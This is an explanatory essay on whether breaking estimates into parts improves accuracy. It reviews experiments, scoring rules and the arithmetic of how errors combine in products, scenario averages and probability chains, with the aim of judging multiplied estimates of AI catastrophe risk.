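# Does breaking an estimate into parts make it more accurate? The record of judgmental decomposition, and what it implies for multiplied probabilities of AI catastrophe

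## What decomposition is and how its accuracy is measured

Judgmental decomposition is a method for estimating something that nobody has measured, or that has not happened yet, by splitting it into parts, judging each part separately and combining the judgments by arithmetic. The alternative is a direct estimate, which is a single judgment of the whole. People decompose quantities, such as next year's sales of a product, and probabilities, such as the chance of a reactor accident, usually because they believe this makes the estimate more accurate. Researchers have been testing that belief since the 1970s.

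*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) asked students at the Wharton School how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. About half the students had to answer outright, and may have had no idea whether 5 million or 500 million was closer. The rest answered six smaller questions, and the researchers did the arithmetic. Suppose a student puts the population at 200 million and the average family at four people, which makes 50 million families. If 80% of families own a camera, 40% of those own a Polaroid, each Polaroid owner uses 5 packs a year and 75% of the film is color, the total is 60 million packs. The true figure was 51 million, according to Polaroid's annual reports, so these invented answers give a closer estimate than most of the real ones did.

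Probabilities can be broken into parts in a similar way. The blogger niplav (2024) gives the example of whether his wife will bring bread home from the bakery today. Someone asked directly might say 60%. The decomposed estimate multiplies the probabilities that she remembers (75%), the car works (99%), the bakery is open (70%) and it has bread left (90%), which gives 47%. The two answers differ by 13 percentage points, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is more accurate.

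The classic argument for decomposition comes from Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, the systematic study of choices under uncertainty. In a 1968 passage that Armstrong and colleagues quote, Raiffa wrote that the spirit of the field is to "divide and conquer" by splitting a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking those through, and pasting the results together with "a logical glue". Armstrong and colleagues add that a person who works in parts can take account of more factors, that computers combine numbers better than people do, and that errors in the parts should partly cancel. In *Subjective Probability*, Clemen and Reilly teach analysts to keep splitting until the experts feel comfortable with each judgment. They also warn that asking for a probability directly works badly when the probability is very small.

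True parts always combine into the true whole, so a person with perfectly consistent beliefs would get the same number by estimating the whole directly or by combining estimates of its parts. Decomposition can change an answer only where someone's beliefs conflict, as they often do. In an experiment in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants first forecast whether a decision maker would act. They then judged how likely she thought success was and how likely success would have to be for her to act. Nearly 64% of them gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their own judgments of the parts.

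Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that his group learned to use such clashes by asking experts a question both ways and confronting them with the inconsistency to make them think harder. A clash shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave language models probability questions with known correct answers, both directly and in parts. When the two answers from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash disagreed widely, the recombined one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

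*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives three conditions under which decomposition should be more accurate than a direct estimate. The target should be hard to judge directly. People should make smaller relative errors on the parts than on the target. And the errors in the parts should not run in the same direction, since someone who overestimates two factors by 20% each overestimates their product by 44%.

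The bread question may well fail on the first count. A husband who has seen whether bread arrived on a hundred afternoons has a better guide than four guesses about cars and opening hours. MacGregor and Armstrong had in mind quantities like the circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would reject both 100 million and anything under 1,000, so they know more than they think. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to underestimate very large numbers and overestimate very small ones, such as one in 10 million, though their own hard problems all involved large numbers.

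The handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* requires that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole. This is hard to check. MacGregor and Armstrong concede that none of their conditions is easy to put into operational terms, and an estimator who already knew the size and direction of each error could correct for it.

### Three forms of decomposition

The film question is a multiplicative decomposition of a quantity:

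Q = a × b × c

If a town has 1,000 households, 30% of them keep a dog, and each household with a dog buys 2 bags of dog food a month, the town buys 1,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 600 bags a month. The factors can be any size, and an error in one changes the answer by the same proportion.

The parts can also be added, as when sales of 40 in the north, 25 in the west and 35 in the center make 100. MacGregor and Armstrong call this segmentation and keep the word "decomposition" for products, but "additive decomposition" is clear enough. Some problems need both multiplication and addition. To estimate American tobacco production, Armstrong and colleagues' students had to work out separate amounts for cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco, which then had to be added up and adjusted for exports.

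Averaging over scenarios works differently. The estimator lists scenarios that exclude one another and cover every possibility, judges the event's probability under each, and weights those judgments by how likely the scenarios are:

P(X) = P(S₁) × P(X | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(X | S₂) + …

The bar means "given". If the chance of drought is 0.3, and a harvest fails with probability 0.8 in a drought and 0.1 otherwise, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The usual name for this method, conditioned assessment, comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. The method also works for quantities, as in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997). If a field yields 2 tonnes in a drought and 5 otherwise, its expected yield is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 tonnes. Because the result is an average, it always lies between the lowest and highest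 scenario judgments.

A probability chain has no such floor. It multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The bread example is a chain with four steps. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can never be larger than its smallest factor, and every extra step lowers it or leaves it the same. Each factor after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5 but P(B | A) is 0.9, the probability of both is 0.45, whereas multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25. The product equals the probability of the final event only if every step is necessary. If a neighbor sometimes drops off a loaf, 0.47 is the chance of getting bread by one route, and the total chance is higher.

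Larger analyses combine chains with scenario averages. In an exercise from Clemen and Reilly, a reactor accident depends on whether the cooling and control systems fail, which both depend on whether the electricity fails. The expert judges nine probabilities: one for the electrical failure, two each for cooling and control (with and without electricity), and four for an accident (one for each combination of working and broken systems). The probability of an accident can then be calculated from these nine, assuming that cooling and control fail independently once the state of the electricity is known.

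These forms of decomposition share a name and some arithmetic, but success with one is weak evidence for another. Students may estimate the number of film packs more accurately in parts because they have no feel for numbers in the tens of millions. Probabilities don't pose that problem unless they are tiny. Similarly, a gain in accuracy from averaging over two scenarios doesn't guarantee a gain from multiplying the probabilities of six steps, because nothing stops the product from approaching zero.

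### Measures of accuracy

For quantities, researchers mostly use the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1. If the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and the imaginary 60 million packs of film have one of about 1.2. The ratio has no units, so an error about film can be compared with an error about bushels of wheat. To summarize a group, researchers take the median or the geometric mean (for ratios of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4, the square root of their product), which limits the effect of one wild guess. The ratio doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, so a group in which everyone guesses five times too high gets the same score as one split evenly between five times too high and five times too low.

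This does not work for a one-off event. The bread either arrives or doesn't, so there is no true probability on record to divide by. Researchers therefore compare many forecasts with their outcomes.

Calibration is the simplest comparison. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she says 60%. If it rains on only 40% of those days, her forecasts are too high. Ranges can be checked the same way. Raiffa asked experts for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time, but they contained it about a third of the time, so the ranges were too narrow. Calibration alone is a weak test, because where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated even though her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* recommends the Brier score instead for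 this reason.

That score comes from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its modern form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his version is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Those forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

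The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is again 0, but worse scores are more negative. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn that sign conventions vary. They put a minus sign in front of the logarithm so that lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
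|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |

Both are proper scores, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, the expected score worsens to 0.30.

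The two scores differ sharply for small probabilities, which long chains tend to produce. Suppose the true chance of something is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, too low by a factor of a hundred. On average, this error worsens the Brier score by about 0.0001, which no realistic experiment would detect. It worsens the log score by about 0.036, which is small but several hundred times larger. A forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong has a log score of minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. A study that reports only Brier scores could therefore fail to detect that a method greatly underestimates the chance of rare events.

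Scores are also hard to compare across sets of questions. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster with no skill can say 10% every day and get a Brier score of 0.09, but where it rains on half of all days, forecasting the average gives 0.25. A fair test of decomposition therefore has to compare it with direct forecasts of the same events.

Measuring the accuracy of probability forecasts also requires many events. Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 40%, and it happens. Ben has the better Brier score, 0.36 against 0.81. But events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten, so Ana may have been exactly right. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If Ana gives a hundred unrelated events a 10% chance each and forty of them happen, that is strong evidence that her probabilities were too low. As MacKay points out, nobody can ever know an event's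 true probability, and luck fades relative to skill only over a long run of forecasts. Estimates of quantities are much easier to check, since Polaroid's accounts are enough to show that a guess was off by a factor of ten.

Prominent estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), such as Joe Carlsmith's from 2022, are made by judging the probability of each step towards catastrophe and multiplying these probabilities. Nobody can yet check such an estimate against the outcome, so trust in it has to be based on how well decomposition has worked elsewhere.

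## How errors in the parts combine

Only experiments can show whether people judge parts better than wholes, but we can calculate how much better they need to judge the parts for decomposition to make the estimate more accurate. That depends on how many parts there are, whether the estimator multiplies or averages them, and whether the errors tend to be in the same direction.

### Products

Since the errors in a product multiply, it helps to take the logarithm of the ratio between estimate and truth, which turns the multiplication into an addition:

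log error of the product = log error of a + log error of b + log error of c

If one factor is doubled and another is halved, the errors cancel exactly. If two factors are each 20% too high, their log errors of 0.18 add up to 0.36, the natural logarithm of the 1.44 in MacGregor and Armstrong's example. If one factor is 20% too high and the other is 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. Four factors that are all 20% too high make the product more than twice as large as it should be.

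Estimators don't know which way their errors will go, but researchers can measure how large such errors usually are. Let s be the standard deviation of each component's log error (roughly, its typical distance from zero), and assume that the log errors average zero over many estimates. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two components, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum, which is its standard deviation squared, contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Adding these up and taking the square root gives

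typical log error of the product = s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

Decomposition is more accurate if this is smaller than the typical log error of a direct estimate. With four components and unrelated errors, the square root is 2, so s has to be less than half the direct error. If r is 0.5, the square root rises to 3.16 and s has to be less than about a third of the direct error. Suppose direct estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. Decomposition is then more accurate if each of the four components is typically wrong by less than a factor of 3.2 when their errors are unrelated, or less than a factor of 2.1 when the correlation is 0.5.

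The table gives the break-even point for other cases, which is the largest component error, relative to the direct error, at which decomposition is still as accurate as a direct estimate. Both errors are measured in logs.

| Number of components | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 32% | 25% |
| 6 | 41% | 22% | 17% |
| 10 | 32% | 13% | 10% |

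Positively correlated errors reduce accuracy more as the number of parts grows, and MacGregor and Armstrong call the effects of correlation "explosive". Such correlation arises easily. Someone who thinks Americans in 1970 were richer than they were will probably overestimate how many families owned a camera, how many of those cameras were Polaroids and how much film each owner bought. Errors can also be negatively correlated, in which case they partly cancel. For example, someone might underestimate how many families owned cameras but overestimate how much film each owner bought, because they imagine camera owners as keen photographers.

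Real components don't all have the same error. If their errors are unrelated, the typical log error of the product is the square root of the sum of their squared typical log errors, so the largest error has the most influence. Three components with log errors of 0.1 and one with 1.0 give a product with an error of 1.015. Knowing the first three perfectly would only reduce that to 1.0. A decomposition that leaves all the uncertainty in one factor therefore does almost nothing to improve accuracy, however many well-known factors it includes.

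One of the problems that MacGregor and Armstrong set in 1994 shows what happens when the parts are as obscure as the whole. They asked people how many Argentines immigrated to the United States each year. The middle half of the direct answers spanned a factor of ten, and so did the middle half of the answers about each component. After recombination, the middle half spanned a factor of almost 140. (Spread among people is only a stand-in for error, since a group can agree and be wrong.)

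The same arithmetic applies to deciding whether to split a component further. Replacing a component with a log error of 0.4 with two unrelated ones with errors of 0.3 each raises the error slightly, to 0.42. If the new errors are 0.25 each, the combined error falls to 0.35. Clemen and Reilly's advice to keep splitting until the expert feels comfortable will work only if feeling comfortable coincides with a large enough drop in error, and it may not.

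Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, observed that analysts had mostly treated how far to decompose an estimate as a matter of judgment. They argued that both the number of parts and the way they are recombined can change the estimate a good deal, and gave examples in which a poor choice made it significantly inaccurate. There is a choice about how to recombine factors even when they are multiplied, because an uncertain factor has no single value to multiply. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. Each averages 2, and multiplying the averages gives 4, which is the right average for the product if the factors are unrelated. If they are always high together or low together, the product is either 1 or 9, and its average is 5.

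The break-even rule leaves out bias, meaning errors that don't average to zero, and treats s as fixed, when asking more questions may make each answer worse. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, relays a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the separate judgments are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many of them that people tire. Most importantly, an estimator facing a new question doesn't know the three numbers the rule needs: the size of the component errors, their correlation, and how wrong a direct guess would have been. Researchers can measure these on questions that have known answers, but anyone applying the results to a new question has to argue that it resembles the old ones.

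### Sums and averages

Adding estimates produces a much smaller percentage error than multiplying them. Suppose a company's sales are 100 in each of four regions, and a manager's estimate for each region is typically wrong by 20, with unrelated errors. The typical error in the total is 20 × √4 = 40, which is 10% of the true 400. Even if every estimate is 20% too high, the total is only 20% too high. Multiplying four factors with unrelated errors of about 20% each gives an answer that is typically wrong by about 40%.

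Conditioned assessment, which averages over scenarios, benefits in the same way. Take two scenarios with known weights of one half, and suppose that the typical error in each judgment is 0.1. The error in the average is

√(0.5² × 0.1² + 0.5² × 0.1²) ≈ 0.07

so if a direct estimate would also have been wrong by 0.1, decomposition has removed almost a third of the error. The gain shrinks if the two judgments share errors. At a correlation of 0.5 the typical error is 0.087, and at a correlation of 1 it is back to 0.1. It also shrinks if one scenario is far more likely than the other, because then there is little to average. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leave an error of 0.09. But as long as the weights are known and each scenario judgment is as good as the direct estimate, averaging can't make the estimate less accurate in this sense. Multiplication can.

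Usually nobody knows the weights. If the harvest again fails with probability 0.8 in a drought and 0.1 otherwise, but droughts now come in half of all years, an error of 0.1 in the chance of drought moves the answer by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07. Combined with the 0.07 from the two scenario judgments, that makes a typical error of about 0.10, which cancels the whole gain from splitting the estimate. If the chances of failure were 0.5 and 0.4, the same error would move the answer by only 0.01. So the more the scenarios matter to the answer, the more the estimator needs to get their weights right.

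Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analyzed the problem in general terms in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, using a measurement model from psychometrics, the field that studies the reliability of mental tests. In such models, a person's answer is a settled judgment plus random error. If someone gives a probability of 0.6 on Monday and 0.7 on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, the difference is due to random error. Ravinder and colleagues derived a formula for the random error in a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its components, and calculated the percentage change in error relative to direct assessment. They advise using decomposition to control error where the components allow it. In the harvest example, that would mean choosing scenarios whose chances the expert can judge well, and putting effort into estimating those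 chances if the scenarios differ a lot.

Estimates with little random error can still be inaccurate, though. A man who says 65% every time he is asked about an event that has a 30% chance is perfectly reliable, but he is wrong by 35 percentage points. A model of reliability can show that decomposition will make his answers steadier, but not that it will move them towards 30%. In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, Kleinmuntz wrote that the critical question was whether the procedure actually leads to better assessments, and therefore proposed experiments to estimate systematic and random error separately. The experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* found gains in both reliability and accuracy.

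Decision analysts have applied the same reasoning to preferences. Someone choosing between apartments can rate each one as a whole, or rate its rent, size and location separately and add up the weighted ratings. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, in *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, worked out when the second method gives more consistent answers. In an experiment reported in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions* (1992), the added-up ratings had significantly less random error, at levels consistent with theoretical bounds. The number of attributes made no significant difference. Because an apartment has no true score, this is evidence only about consistency, and it concerns sums, not products.

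An estimator can't keep reducing error just by adding scenarios, because adding them provides no new information. With equal known weights and unrelated errors of 0.1, the averaging formula gives an error of 0.05 for four scenarios, 0.01 for a hundred and 0.001 for ten thousand. But errors about ten thousand slightly different scenarios would mostly be the same error repeated, and nobody could judge the weights.

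In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, Andradòttir and Bier point out that earlier analyses unreasonably assumed that three things stay constant as the number of scenarios grows: how informative the scenarios are, how precisely people estimate the quantity under each, and how precisely they estimate the weights. For some of these parameters, this is mathematically impossible. For example, two scenarios have an average weight of 0.5, so an error of 0.1 is tolerable, but with a hundred scenarios the same error would be ten times the average weight of 0.01.

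Andradòttir and Bier let the parameters change with the number of scenarios and found three kinds of case. In the first, decomposition is never worthwhile. In the second, it helps only near the best number of scenarios, and an analyst who uses too few or too many would do better to ask for the estimate directly. In the third, which earlier analyses had not found, it always helps. Andradòttir and Bier concentrated on small numbers of scenarios because these are the most likely in practice. Which case applies depends on how quickly a particular expert's judgments get worse as the number of scenarios grows, which has to be measured.

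The choice of scenarios matters as well as their number. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modelled how this choice affects the average value within each scenario and the uncertainty that remains there. If people can estimate the scenarios' probabilities reasonably precisely, which was also the deciding condition in the harvest example above, the results resemble those for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups and samples each one. A pollster measuring incomes gains most when incomes differ between groups but are similar within each group. Similarly, dividing years by whether there is a drought helps in estimating a harvest, whereas dividing them into odd and even years does not.

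### Chains of probabilities

A probability chain is a product, so the first formula applies to it. But people's errors tend to be about the same number of percentage points for likely and unlikely steps, and an error of that size matters much more when the step is unlikely. The accuracy of a chain therefore depends mostly on its least likely steps. An error of 0.05 is half of a step whose true probability is 0.1, but less than 6% of a step at 0.9. Six steps of 0.9, each judged with an unrelated error of 0.05, have a product of 0.53 with a typical error of about 0.07. Adding a single step of 0.1 with the same typical error makes the chain typically wrong by about half its true value.

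Random errors alone do not make a product of many probabilities too low on average, though many people suspect they do. Suppose two steps each have a true probability of 0.5, and people judge each to be 0.4 or 0.6 equally often. If the errors are unrelated, the four possible products are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36, which average to the correct answer, 0.25. This holds for any number of steps, because the average of a product of unrelated estimates is the product of their averages.

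If the errors are positively correlated, the average estimate is too high. If two steps each have a true probability of 0.5, a person who judges both at 0.4 half the time and both at 0.6 the other half gets either 0.16 or 0.36, which average 0.26. For two steps the excess equals the covariance of the errors, here 0.01, or 4% of the true probability. This percentage grows with the number of steps. With six steps of 0.5 and perfectly correlated errors of the same size, the true probability is 0.016 and the average estimate is 0.025, about 60% too high.

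When errors are unrelated, the estimates are right on average but most of them are too low, so the average is little reassurance to someone who has only one estimate. In the example with six steps of 0.5, an estimator who judges three steps too high and three too low gets 0.014, slightly below the true 0.016. About 66% of all estimators end up too low, and a minority who are much too high bring the average up to the true value.

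All this assumes that each step's errors average zero. That assumption is hard to meet for very likely steps, because no estimate can exceed 1. If a step's true probability is 0.98, an estimate can be at most 0.02 too high, but it can easily be 0.2 too low.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed a simple mechanism that would push likely steps down and unlikely ones up. In their model, people estimate how often something happens by counting remembered episodes, and each time they check an episode there is a small probability d of misreading it. Say someone remembers 100 days, 90 of them rainy, and d is 0.1. On average they correctly read 81 of the rainy days as rainy, and wrongly read one of the ten dry days as rainy. They count 82 and report 82% instead of 90%. In general, if the true probability is p,

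average judgment = (1 − 2d)p + d

A probability of 0.5 stays the same, but 0.1 becomes 0.18. The individual misreadings are random, but they don't cancel. If most remembered days are rainy, for example, there are far more chances to miss rain than to imagine it.

If six independent steps each have a true probability of 0.9 but are judged at 0.82, the estimated product is 0.30 instead of 0.53. If two independent steps each have a true probability of 0.1 but are judged at 0.18, the estimated product is 0.032 instead of 0.01. When a chain contains both kinds of step, these errors can nearly cancel.

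| Chain | True probability | Product of the judged steps | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps of 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Six steps of 0.9 and one of 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Two steps of 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.11 |

The last column applies the same formula to a direct judgment of the whole event, since the model assumes that people count remembered cases of "A and B" just as they count cases of A. For the six likely steps, the direct judgment is nearly perfect, while decomposition gives an answer that is much too low. For the two unlikely steps, both methods overestimate, but decomposition is much closer to the true probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and others argue that multiplying probabilities reliably gives answers that are too low. In this model, that is true when most of the steps are likely, but not when unlikely steps dominate.

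An error rate of 0.1 is low compared with the rate suggested by Costello and Watts's data. They asked 66 students about the weather in Ireland, including the chance that a day would be rainy, windy but not rainy, and rainy or windy. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. In the model, each judgment contributes one d, so the sum of the first two estimates should exceed the third by d. Across four sums of this kind, the average excess was 25 percentage points, which suggests that d is about 0.25. At that rate, six steps of 0.9 would yield 0.12, and two steps of 0.1 would yield 0.09.

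Each step in a chain is conditional on the earlier ones. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, extended the model to conditional questions such as "if it is cloudy, how likely is rain?" In this model, people sometimes misread whether it rained and also count some clear days as cloudy, so the chance of rain on clear days affects their answer. Suppose half of all days are cloudy, and it rains on 90% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. With d at 0.1, the simple formula gives an average answer of 0.82, but the full model gives 0.76, because a tenth of the days that people count as cloudy were clear. The estimated chance of a cloudy and rainy day is then 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, when the true chance is 0.45. Chains in which each step makes the next much more likely are subject to this additional error. If the steps are unrelated, the full model gives the same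 product as the simple formula.

In the 2016 experiment, 60 students' direct judgments of the probability of "A and B" exceeded the product of their own component judgments by 0.10 to 0.14 on average. The model predicts a gap of about half of d, which was 0.235, so the fit is good. But Costello and Watts compared the students' answers with one another, not with weather records, so the gap shows that decomposition lowers the estimate but not that it makes the estimate more accurate.

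Judged probabilities are easier to compare with true ones for marbles than for weather. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), students watched 40 marbles being drawn from each of several boxes. In two boxes 95% of the marbles were solid-colored, and the students on average put the chance of drawing one at about 0.83. They put a true probability of 0.80 at 0.71, and one of 0.05 at about 0.25. Their estimates of the components were therefore closer to 0.5 than the true probabilities were, even though they had just seen the evidence. Multiplying six judgments of 0.83 would give 0.33, but the true probability of drawing a solid-colored marble in all six draws from 95% boxes is 0.74.

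### Whether the fault lies in judging or in combining

The students in the marble experiment also judged the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once, and overestimated it by about 0.17 on average. Unlike Costello and Watts, Nilsson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that most people take a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the smaller one, instead of multiplying them. With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 combine to 0.56 instead of the correct 0.40.

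How much decomposition helps depends heavily on which account is right. If people judge components well but combine them badly, a calculator can solve the problem by doing the combining. If every judgment is pulled towards 0.5, the calculator multiplies the distortion. The evidence conflicts. On the noise account, people whose answers fluctuate more should more often commit the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone. Nilsson and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two, but Costello and Watts found one in their data. *The Bayesian Sampler*, which attributes the incoherence to Bayesian inference instead, reports that one of the sums that should average zero under the noise model does so across events but deviates predictably for particular pairs.

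There is good evidence that people combine probabilities badly. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, describes football bettors who had bet regularly for ten years or more and could translate bookmakers' odds into probabilities very accurately. Yet when researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, the bettors rated the combined bet as more probable than the original and would pay more for it. The difficulty seems to be multiplication. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, restated problems in logarithms so that people could add instead, and their answers improved. In one experiment that Juslin recounts, participants given instructions for the logarithmic version agreed perfectly with the correct rule, while those given instructions for the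 ordinary version still did poorly.

This supports letting a machine do the arithmetic, but the same research group also found evidence against multiplying. Juslin, Nilsson and Winman (2009) simulated what happens when the component probabilities are only rough estimates, for instance from small samples. Nilsson and colleagues report that the weighted average then correlated with the true combined probability as well as the product did. Sundh and Denrell, in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, report a higher correlation for the average.

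For example, suppose someone has seen A happen in none of five cases. Their estimate for A is zero, and so is the product of A with anything else, whether B is nearly certain or very rare. The product therefore reflects nothing they know about B. A weighted average reflects some of it, and so ranks the combinations better. A statistician would instead avoid the problem by giving A an estimate above zero. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for A after five failures is one in seven. Sundh and Denrell show that two flat planes closely approximate the best possible estimate of this kind, and that the weighted average is one such approximation. They also argue that the usual explanation for why simple rules succeed, that their lower random variation makes up for their bias, is incomplete.

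But correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the right order. The weighted average is systematically too high, and it can never fall below the smallest component. Averaging six steps of 0.9 gives 0.9, when the chance that all six happen is 0.53 if they are independent. The average may be good enough for choosing the most likely of twenty combinations, but not for judging whether a disaster has a 1% or a 10% chance.

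The simulations suggest correcting rough probabilities before multiplying them, but the direction of the correction depends on the source of the error. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.82 for each of six independent steps. Multiplying these figures uncorrected gives 0.30. If the forecaster misreads a tenth of remembered cases, as in the noise model, the true probability of each step is probably nearer 0.9, and the product should be 0.53. If the 0.82 comes from having seen each step happen in nine cases out of eleven, and all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for each step is ten thirteenths, or 0.77, and the product should be 0.21. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the forecaster's earlier judgments with what happened, because the six answers are the same in both cases.

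## Experiments on estimating unknown quantities

Almanacs and company reports record many numbers that most people have never seen, so researchers can ask people to estimate one and then measure how wrong they are. Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 students the question about Polaroid film and up to four others, which asked for the number of families living in the United States in 1970, students who dropped out of high school in 1969, pounds of tobacco the country produced in 1969, and postcards received in a radio contest. The station received 66.5 million cards in the contest, which promised a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most with "Carefree Sugarless Gum" written on them by hand.

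Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the decomposed versions without knowing the true answers. They looked for parts that mattered about equally and that people knew something about, and often asked for percentages, which have to lie between 0 and 100. For the contest, students estimated the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the percentage of people in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. Students who got the direct questions were free to break them up on their own, but few wrote down any calculations.

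The table gives the median error ratio for direct and then decomposed estimates in three groups of about 50 students.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Contest | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

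Decomposition was significantly more accurate in nine of the 13 comparisons and less accurate in only one, where the difference was tiny. It was particularly good at preventing huge errors. Across all groups, 64% of the direct estimates for tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. For tobacco, decomposition divided the median error ratio by 49 in the first group, but only by 2.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The gain varied mostly because the direct answers did. Their median error ratio ranged from 9 to 103 among students at the same school. With only about 25 people giving each kind of answer, a few wild guesses can move the median a long way. The researchers also varied the instructions, the wording and the order of the questions, and offered the second group cash prizes, which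 made no clear difference. Over all 13 comparisons, decomposition reduced the error ratio by a median factor of 1.9.

Armstrong and colleagues had predicted that decomposition would help most where people knew least. The families question fits, since direct answers were already close and left little room for improvement. The contest question fits less well, because decomposition helped but the estimates were still wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose metropolitan Philadelphia had 5 million people, 6% of them were in high school and a fifth of those took part. Each of the 60,000 participants would then have had to write more than 1,100 cards. Few people would guess that many, however well they knew the city. The number of cards per student was the surprising part of the contest, and people still had to estimate it in one step when the question was split up.

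### Who writes the decomposition

In these experiments, the researchers had already done much of the work by deciding what the parts should be. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic varied how much of this help people received in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* (1988). They asked 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ, under five conditions:

- One group got no help.
- Another listed the factors that seemed relevant before answering.
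- A third group made such a list and estimated every item on it.
- A fourth estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, then gave an overall answer without being told how to combine them.
- The last group had the same parts and instructions for combining them.

With more help, people generally gave more accurate answers and agreed more with one another. The researchers warned that the result has limited practical relevance, because forecasters usually have to write the decomposition as well as fill it in.

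People seem to benefit much less from decompositions they write themselves. In a small side test in 1975, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break down two problems themselves and gave another 11 ready-made decompositions of the same problems. The first group was less accurate on both problems, but with so few people the differences weren't significant.

In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) taught people to write decompositions. Participants saw a wrong answer to a question and decided whether it was too high or too low. They did this four times, took a tutorial on decomposition, and then did it four more times, writing out a decomposition for each question. Most learned to write usable ones, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, when guessing would give 50%, and the improvement was marginally significant.

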